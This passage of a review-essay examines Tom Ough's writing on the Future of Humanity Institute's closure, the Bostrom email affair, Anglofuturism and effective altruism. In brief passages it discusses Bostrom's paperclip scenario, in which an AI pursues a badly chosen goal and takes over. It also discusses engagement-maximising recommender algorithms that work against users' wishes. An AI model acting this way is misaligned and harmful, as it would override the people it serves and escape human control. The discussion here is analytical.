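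Some of the fault was Bostrom's. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme that brought young researchers into FHI, resigned in August 2021. His letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who didn't put enough effort into communicating with staff. He also wrote that Bostrom had put his own research before the institute's relationship with the university, and that this had harmed FHI. Ough describes the letter as gentle in tone but serious in substance. Someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed it to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", that it came from an EA culture of extreme openness, and that it had set FHI back by about a year.

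Bostrom's reply addresses the damage the letter did but not its criticisms. Sandberg, a loyal colleague, largely concedes them. Under the heading "Where we failed", he writes that FHI didn't invest enough in university politics, made serious missteps in its communications and "somewhat failed" to delegate as it grew. Ough reports in a footnote that in 2019 FHI's staff listed threats to its existence in a shared document, and that many of them suggested administrative trouble. The list apparently stayed private and never influenced anyone. Another suggestion on it was that too much of FHI's research had the same problem.

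The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Hammond learned that FHI was closing when an IT worker came to collect his computer in March 2024. Oxford told Bostrom that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. Bostrom said the closure came as a relief and told Ough he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

Ough agrees that FHI's leaders managed it badly, but he still seems to think that Oxford threw away something valuable. Within four months of FHI's closure, he writes, Oxford announced a lab that sounded much like it, except for "an entirely new set of staff" and much more reverence for classical philosophy.

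### Bostrom's email

In 1996 Bostrom, aged 23, wrote to an online group of transhumanists during a discussion about expressing ideas offensively. He said he believed that black people are less intelligent than white people, then used a racial slur to show how most people would hear that claim. He also wrote that he didn't dislike black people or think it right to treat them badly. He says he apologised within a day.

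Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who had become a critic of the movement, later found the email. Bostrom heard that Torres was likely to publish it, so he published it himself in January 2023, with a new apology. He repudiated the email, called it disgusting and said that unequal access to education, food and healthcare was deeply unfair. On whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, he said only that this wasn't his area of expertise. Some readers, including people at FHI, disliked the apology too, and Crary calls it racist in itself. The university suspended Bostrom and investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it didn't consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

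Ough reports all this fully and almost without comment. He prints the email's worst passages, including the slur, which Asterisk had redacted. He says that Torres and other critics thought the affair showed longtermism to be "motivated by a hateful form of eugenics", but he neither accepts nor rejects that view. He makes one visible error, saying that Torres found the email seventeen years after Bostrom wrote it, when the gap was about ten years longer.

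Oxford's finding, which Ough gives a little later, was about whether Bostrom was a racist and whether he was sincere. In the passage Ough quotes, the university didn't tell Bostrom whether the apology was adequate or whether longtermism has anything to do with eugenics, so the finding doesn't answer the critics' charge. One old email is poor evidence about a whole philosophy, but Ough doesn't make that argument. He plainly believes that the affair hurt FHI, but he doesn't say what he thinks of the email itself.

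### Carla Cremer and Seth Baum

Carla Cremer is the harsher of the two critics whom Ough added for the book. She told Ough that FHI's research was often poor and might even have harmed people's understanding of global risk. She objects to sorting existential risks into separate categories such as AI, pandemics and climate change. She would instead look at the overall level of risk in the system, and at the people, institutions and incentives that raise it.

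Ough illustrates Cremer's argument with factory farming. The existential-risk community promotes better protective equipment, which would help in the next pandemic, but changing how we farm might prevent it. Factory farms make it more likely that diseases will pass from animals to people, and they survive because a few companies take the profits while everybody shares the danger. Ough writes in his own voice that "we have ignored these signals", so he evidently finds the reasoning persuasive. Cremer compared the farms to a brain overriding its body's signs of stress, and said that Bostrom's autocratic leadership had overridden the signs of trouble at FHI in the same way.

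Ough then gives, in brackets, FHI's usual reply that looking for underlying causes is valid but unlikely to bring quick results, especially for a small institution. FHI was too small to reform world farming, but a lack of quick results is an odd excuse for an institute that existed to free people from short-term demands. Sandberg even counts FHI's long-term perspective among its greatest strengths.

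The reply also leaves out Cremer's complaint about quality. Ough leaves this complaint as Cremer's opinion, and neither of them names a bad paper, so it is hard to assess. Sandberg reports that FHI produced 40 journal papers in roughly its first 20 months, and concedes that it may have written a fair number of them to satisfy its funders.

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, is gentler. He considers Bostrom's best-known AI thought experiment out of date. In it, a powerful AI told to improve a paperclip factory's output turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Baum told Ough that AI seemed to be developing into many systems, and that he no longer expected a single one to break out and take over. But he thought it harsh to call the forecast a mistake, because Bostrom made it before much useful AI existed, and he said the technology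 might yet turn back in that direction. He also praised FHI for backing up its fame with serious research. Ough prints no other reply to Cremer on the quality of FHI's work.

Baum was wise to hedge. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, and the paperclip story illustrates how a capable system can do terrible harm while pursuing a badly chosen goal, whether there is one such system or many. Ough only reports Baum's view, and his own last line, about AGI coming soon, suggests that he is still interested in Bostrom's kind of forecast.

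### Did *Superintelligence* help to start the race?

Ough himself worries that *Superintelligence* may have encouraged some of the people Bostrom wanted to alarm. In February 2015 Altman, then 29 and newly in charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the book "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. Readers who come away believing that a superintelligent machine could end humanity will also believe that such a machine is possible and would be immensely powerful. Cautious readers might conclude that nobody should build it yet, but ambitious ones might decide to build it before somebody less careful does.

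FHI's term for this would be "information hazard", though Ough doesn't use it here. Bostrom had also anticipated something like it in the fable that inspired the book's cover. In the fable, some sparrows look for an owl's egg, hoping to raise a helper, and ignore the one sparrow who wants to learn how to tame owls before they bring one home.

Ough says only that this is "possible", and his only evidence is Altman's praise. There is also some evidence against it. DeepMind, one of the companies trying to build advanced AI, didn't need *Superintelligence* to get started. Sandberg records that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, spoke at an FHI conference in January 2011, more than three years before the book came out, although this also shows that he was already in contact with FHI.

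When Ough asked whether FHI had been a success, Bostrom said it was very hard to know how the reactions and counter-reactions would turn out. He added that if it is better for humanity to be able to reflect on these matters, FHI had helped to speed up that reflection. This is only reassuring if the reflection has kept pace with the technology being built, and Ough doesn't press him on that point.

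## Where he disagrees with effective altruists

Ough mostly leaves complaints about the movement's conduct to other people, but he has his own doubts about its ideals. He expressed nearly all of them in his EA Forum session in August 2025, where his last answer was the most important.

Oscar Sykes had asked him what EA gets wrong and Anglofuturism gets right, and vice versa. EA, Ough replied in Tremlett and Ough, is "not very good at envisaging futures" that would appeal to people or seem like home to them. He thought Anglofuturism did much better. Its more tasteful versions draw on "Lindy-er aesthetics" and respond more to "the natural human inclination towards kinship". ("Lindy" is slang for the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. A Lindy style of building has already pleased people for centuries.)

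Ough seems to argue that people feel at home in a future only if it contains things they already know and people they regard as their own, and that the futures effective altruists describe contain so little of either that few people would want to live in them. His description of those futures is fair to the writing he knows best. In the FHI chapter, he quotes Bostrom citing an estimate that every century's delay in colonising our supercluster of galaxies loses at least 10^46 potential lives, and nobody can picture living in a colonised supercluster.

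Ough doesn't say what kind of fault this is. He may mean only that EA is unpersuasive, in which case it could keep its philosophy and write about it more vividly. Or he may mean that a future full of contented people who belonged nowhere would be worse than EA's calculations imply. His mention of kinship suggests the second.

### What Anglofuturism is

In an October 2025 article for UnHerd, Ough traces Anglofuturism to Twitter in about 2022, when anonymous accounts began using AI to make tongue-in-cheek pictures of a futuristic Britain. UnHerd's *The Case for Anglofuturism* (2025), an event notice, instead credits his colleague Aris Roussinos with coining the term. Ough says Anglofuturism has no coherent ideology. Its followers tend to like technology and infrastructure, resent Britain's decline and distrust "apparent quick fixes such as mass immigration". They imagine a country that raises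 land from the sea, exploits its Antarctic territory and puts small nuclear reactors under village greens. Ough wants a future that is "both familiar and exciting".

Some of this is a joke. On their podcast, *Anglofuturism*, Ough and Drysdale pretend to broadcast from a thatched space station, and their April 2026 episode renouncing economic growth was an April Fools' prank. The show's producer wrote in the New Statesman (2025) that a love of the "patently and patriotically ridiculous" brought the three of them together. But Robert Jenrick, then a Conservative frontbencher, called himself an Anglofuturist in June 2025, and Ough is plainly serious about the parts on planning law and nuclear power.

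In May 2026 Nicholas Boys Smith, who campaigns for more beautiful buildings, offered some evidence for Ough's view of aesthetics as a guest on the podcast. He told Ough and Drysdale about surveys in Britain, America, Holland and Norway in which large majorities, often 70 to 90 per cent, preferred the same things, such as texture and gentle symmetry. He added that people who live in places they find attractive are healthier, though healthy people may just be better able to afford such places. The surveys suggest that a popular future would look more like an old town than most science fiction does. But Boys Smith also said that towns take similar shapes from Stockholm to Marrakesh. If nearly everyone likes the same streets, an effective altruist could want them built for everyone without giving special weight to kinship.

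Critics mostly object to Anglofuturism's nostalgia. O'Reilly (2025), in *Anglofuturism won't save Britain*, describes a homogeneous country with the demographics and cultural dominance of the 1850s and the technology of the 2050s. Melhuish (2025), in *A new Elizabethan age*, finds similar nostalgia in the politics behind ARIA, the research agency Ough has consulted for. In his UnHerd article, Ough complains that the campaign group Hope not Hate treated a loose online joke as a unified and dangerous movement. When Sykes asked whether an atheist could be an Anglofuturist, Ough said that he wasn't religious and that anybody could enjoy the idea of a "Bishopric of Mars".

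That deals with religion but not with kinship. Kin are relatives, so in a country of nearly 70 million people the word has to mean something looser, whether common descent, a shared history or just citizenship. O'Reilly's objection is strong if kinship means common descent but weak if it means citizenship, and Ough didn't define the word.

### Kinship and the drowning child

Singer's drowning child argument, which Ord accepted in full, is a good test of the disagreement. In the book, Ough expects many readers to accept a duty to the child in the pond, but observes that they often don't accept a duty to the child far away.

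Those readers must think that something relevant has changed. The difference could be certainty, since you can see whether you have saved the child in the pond. Ord's research into charities was partly an answer to that worry. It could also be that we owe more to our own people, but the child in the pond is a stranger too. Anyone who attributes their hesitation to kinship has to explain why an unknown local child counts as kin.

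Ough himself gave the effective altruist's reply, writing that somebody truly impartial would "probably be unimpressed by a worldview that is informed by kinship" and might also find Anglofuturism "overly whimsical in a world that's on fire". "It depends on your moral calibration," he wrote, but he didn't give his own. The word "calibration" fits because people can favour their own to different degrees.

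Suppose, with invented figures, that £100,000 would save twenty-five lives abroad or one in Britain. An impartial donor would give the money abroad, and so would a donor who counts a compatriot's life as worth five foreign lives. Only a donor who counts it as worth more than twenty-five would keep the money in Britain. So a moderate attachment to one's own country makes little difference to where life-saving donations should go. It makes more difference to gifts that save no lives, such as repairing the village church. An impartial donor would ask what else the money could do, while a donor with local attachments could see the church being their own as a reason to give.

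Kinship does more to weaken the case for longtermism. If a donor's concern halves with each generation and the population stays level, the next generation counts for half as much as the present one, the one after for a quarter, and so on. All future generations together then count for no more than the people alive today, and Bostrom's 10^46 lives hardly matter. But this donor should still worry about extinction, because cutting the chance that everybody dies by one in a thousand saves about eight million of the people now living, on average. Ough can therefore support pandemic prevention and AI safety without accepting impartiality, and this donor and an impartial one might well fund the same laboratory.

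An Anglofuturist might also care as much about his country's distant descendants as its nearer ones. Ough comes close to this in a 2026 episode of the Anglofuturism podcast, *Jilly Cooper's Rivals, Cosine's sovereign AI, and Shabana Mahmood's spaceport gambit*, where he argues that immigration is a futurist issue because its effects last for generations. He and Drysdale put the cost of letting recent arrivals settle permanently at about £292,000 a person, for perhaps two million people. A longtermist would approve of looking so far ahead, but an impartial one would also count what the migrants and their children gain, which could change the conclusion even if the cost estimate is right.

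### AI that is safe but unwelcome

Ough's other main criticism is of the AI safety community, and it doesn't depend on kinship. He told Sykes that AI might turn out safe "in an X-risk sort of way" and still create "a world we wouldn't want to bring into existence". His example was recommender algorithms, which choose the next post or video a user sees. They typically learn from what keeps people watching, so if quarrels hold attention better than news of friends, users see more quarrels. This doesn't kill anyone, and users choose to keep scrolling, but many later wish they had done something else. Ough called these algorithms "already extractive" and thought that more powerful AI could easily make the problem worse.

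He would like more attention to AI that is "conducive to fulfilment" as well as "helpful, honest and harmless", which is how developers often say an AI assistant should behave. He admitted he had "no idea" what such AI would look like, and he didn't want to invoke "paternalism and nannying".

The two admissions are connected, because a designer who tries to avoid building a recommender algorithm that gives people whatever they click on may end up building a nanny that overrides their clicks for their own good. The designer could try to avoid both by asking people, at a calm moment, how they want to spend their time, and then holding the system to their answers. But people can be wrong about that too, and a company funded by advertising would lose money by doing this. Ough credited his friends at the Meaning Alignment Institute with a lot of work on the problem.

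An effective altruist could answer that the definition of existential risk already covers this, since machines that wasted everybody's attention for ever might permanently ruin humanity's prospects. But the definition covers only the worst case, and Ough also seems to have in mind a world that survives and is merely disappointing.

### What longtermists say about good futures

Longtermists had begun to address this before Ough raised it. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about a world in which the development of superintelligent AI has gone well. In an interview while he was promoting the book, Bostrom told Ough that his outlook hadn't fundamentally changed. When he wrote *Superintelligence*, he said, the dangers had seemed urgent, and there was less hurry to develop "a very granular picture of what the upside could be". His answer partly supports Ough's point, since one of the people who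 shaped longtermism had deliberately put off describing the good future.

The fuller answer comes from Forethought, the Oxford nonprofit where MacAskill, Ord and others from FHI's circle now work. One subject of MacAskill's 2025 essay series *Better Futures* is what character AI systems should have, which is close to what Ough was asking for. He discussed the series on the Future of Life Institute's *We're Not Ready for AGI (with Will MacAskill)* (2025). *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues against Bostrom's principle of Maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an OK outcome. The principle implies that anyone who wants to improve humanity's long-term prospects should focus overwhelmingly on reducing existential risk.

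They argue that Maxipok makes sense only if nearly every possible future is either almost worthless or almost as good as it could be. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and that its future if it survives would be worth 10 per cent of the best possible one. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best. Removing all the risk would raise that to 10 per cent, while making the surviving future twice as good would raise it to 16 per cent, even with the risk unchanged. If survival almost guaranteed a near-perfect future, there would be little left to improve except the chance of surviving.

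The effort would be wasted if later generations undid it. In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi reply that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, and that people alive now can influence which ones do. On this view, recommender algorithms would matter a great deal if they shaped the values that got locked in.

Forethought largely agrees with Ough on AI, but it doesn't give him a future to feel at home in. MacAskill explained why in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026. He said we shouldn't aim for a specific utopia, because we don't know enough about what the best future would be, and making today's best guesses permanent could lock in errors we can't yet see. This is a good argument against imposing a vision but a weaker one against describing one, since people can reject a picture they dislike. For example,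 they could reject the idea of a Wetherspoons pub on the Moon, which appears in UnHerd's video discussion with Ough and Roussinos, *Can Anglofuturism save Britain?* (2025).

### An alliance with the progress movement

Despite his criticisms, Ough is still willing to work with effective altruists, and he would like them to have more allies. He suggested the progress movement, whose members study what drives economic and technological progress and campaign for more of it. He told Alejandro Acelas in Tremlett and Ough that both groups think about problems in numbers and like big ideas. He imagined them as a "double act" that would try to "make AI go well without going badly". His own career partly fits that description, as he has consulted for Longview and done research for the Institute for Progress.

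The two sides of the alliance can easily agree on pandemics, since both would welcome germ-killing light and wastewater monitoring. Agreeing on AI is harder, because people who mainly want growth will usually want a powerful new model sooner, while those who mainly fear catastrophe will want more time to test it. Ough's phrase is compatible with both wishes and doesn't indicate which should take priority.

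He has since made fun of much the same formula. In December 2026, *Analogue Andy doesn't get AI* (Ough, 2026) mocked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, for taking so long to notice AI. Ough predicted that Burnham would soon share the "revelatory insight" that Britain should capture AI's benefits while mitigating the risks. He also objects to Burnham's dismantling of the science and technology department, where he thinks Whitehall did its best work on AI, and calls the AI Security Institute the best of its kind in the world.

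### His doubts about the West

When Angelina Li asked what a second book on catastrophic risks might cover, Ough said it had become "less obvious" to him that the West was on the right track, or that progress was more or less bound to happen. He wasn't sure this counted as a global catastrophic risk, but thought it was his most likely next subject. His UnHerd author page lists a related piece from before that conversation, "Is Sinofuturism coming for the West?" (May 2025), and one from after it, "MAGA's Dark Abundance mission" (October).

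Ough has two reasons for worrying, one global and one national. He told the effective altruists that somebody should work out how good it would be "for the world" if the West sorted out its economy. An impartial person could accept that, since rich democracies pay for a lot of vaccines and AI safety research. In UnHerd two months later, he complained of stagnant wages, high taxes, a country that can't build a reservoir, governments that imported workers instead of fostering technology, the failures of multiculturalism and an elite that disdains its own home. He concluded that the status quo was dangerous, not Anglofuturism.

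The two reasons could lead to different conclusions. If Asia prospered while Britain declined and the world as a whole gained, an impartial observer would be content, but the October article's author surely wouldn't be. AI raises the same problem. Drysdale says in Anglofuturism that a country without its own leading model will become a vassal, whereas MacAskill told Wiblin that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor.

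Ough has also given more space to suspicion of the movement's donors. In 2025 he called it contrarian to think that longtermists do the bidding of Big Tech. In *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, published in September 2026, Ough (2026) reported a version of that charge at some length. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Another researcher, Parker Thayer, pointed out that "AI doomers" had quickly spread the message. According to Thayer, the doomers and the AI companies belong to overlapping funding networks, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which was once FHI's biggest donor. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, who helps fund another of the networks, have both invested in Anthropic.

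Ough includes the investors' answer that they put money into Anthropic to help steer it. Their stake is a conflict of interest that readers should know about. But the quick spread of Coxon's post is poor evidence of a plot, because people who have feared AI for years would have shared it anyway.
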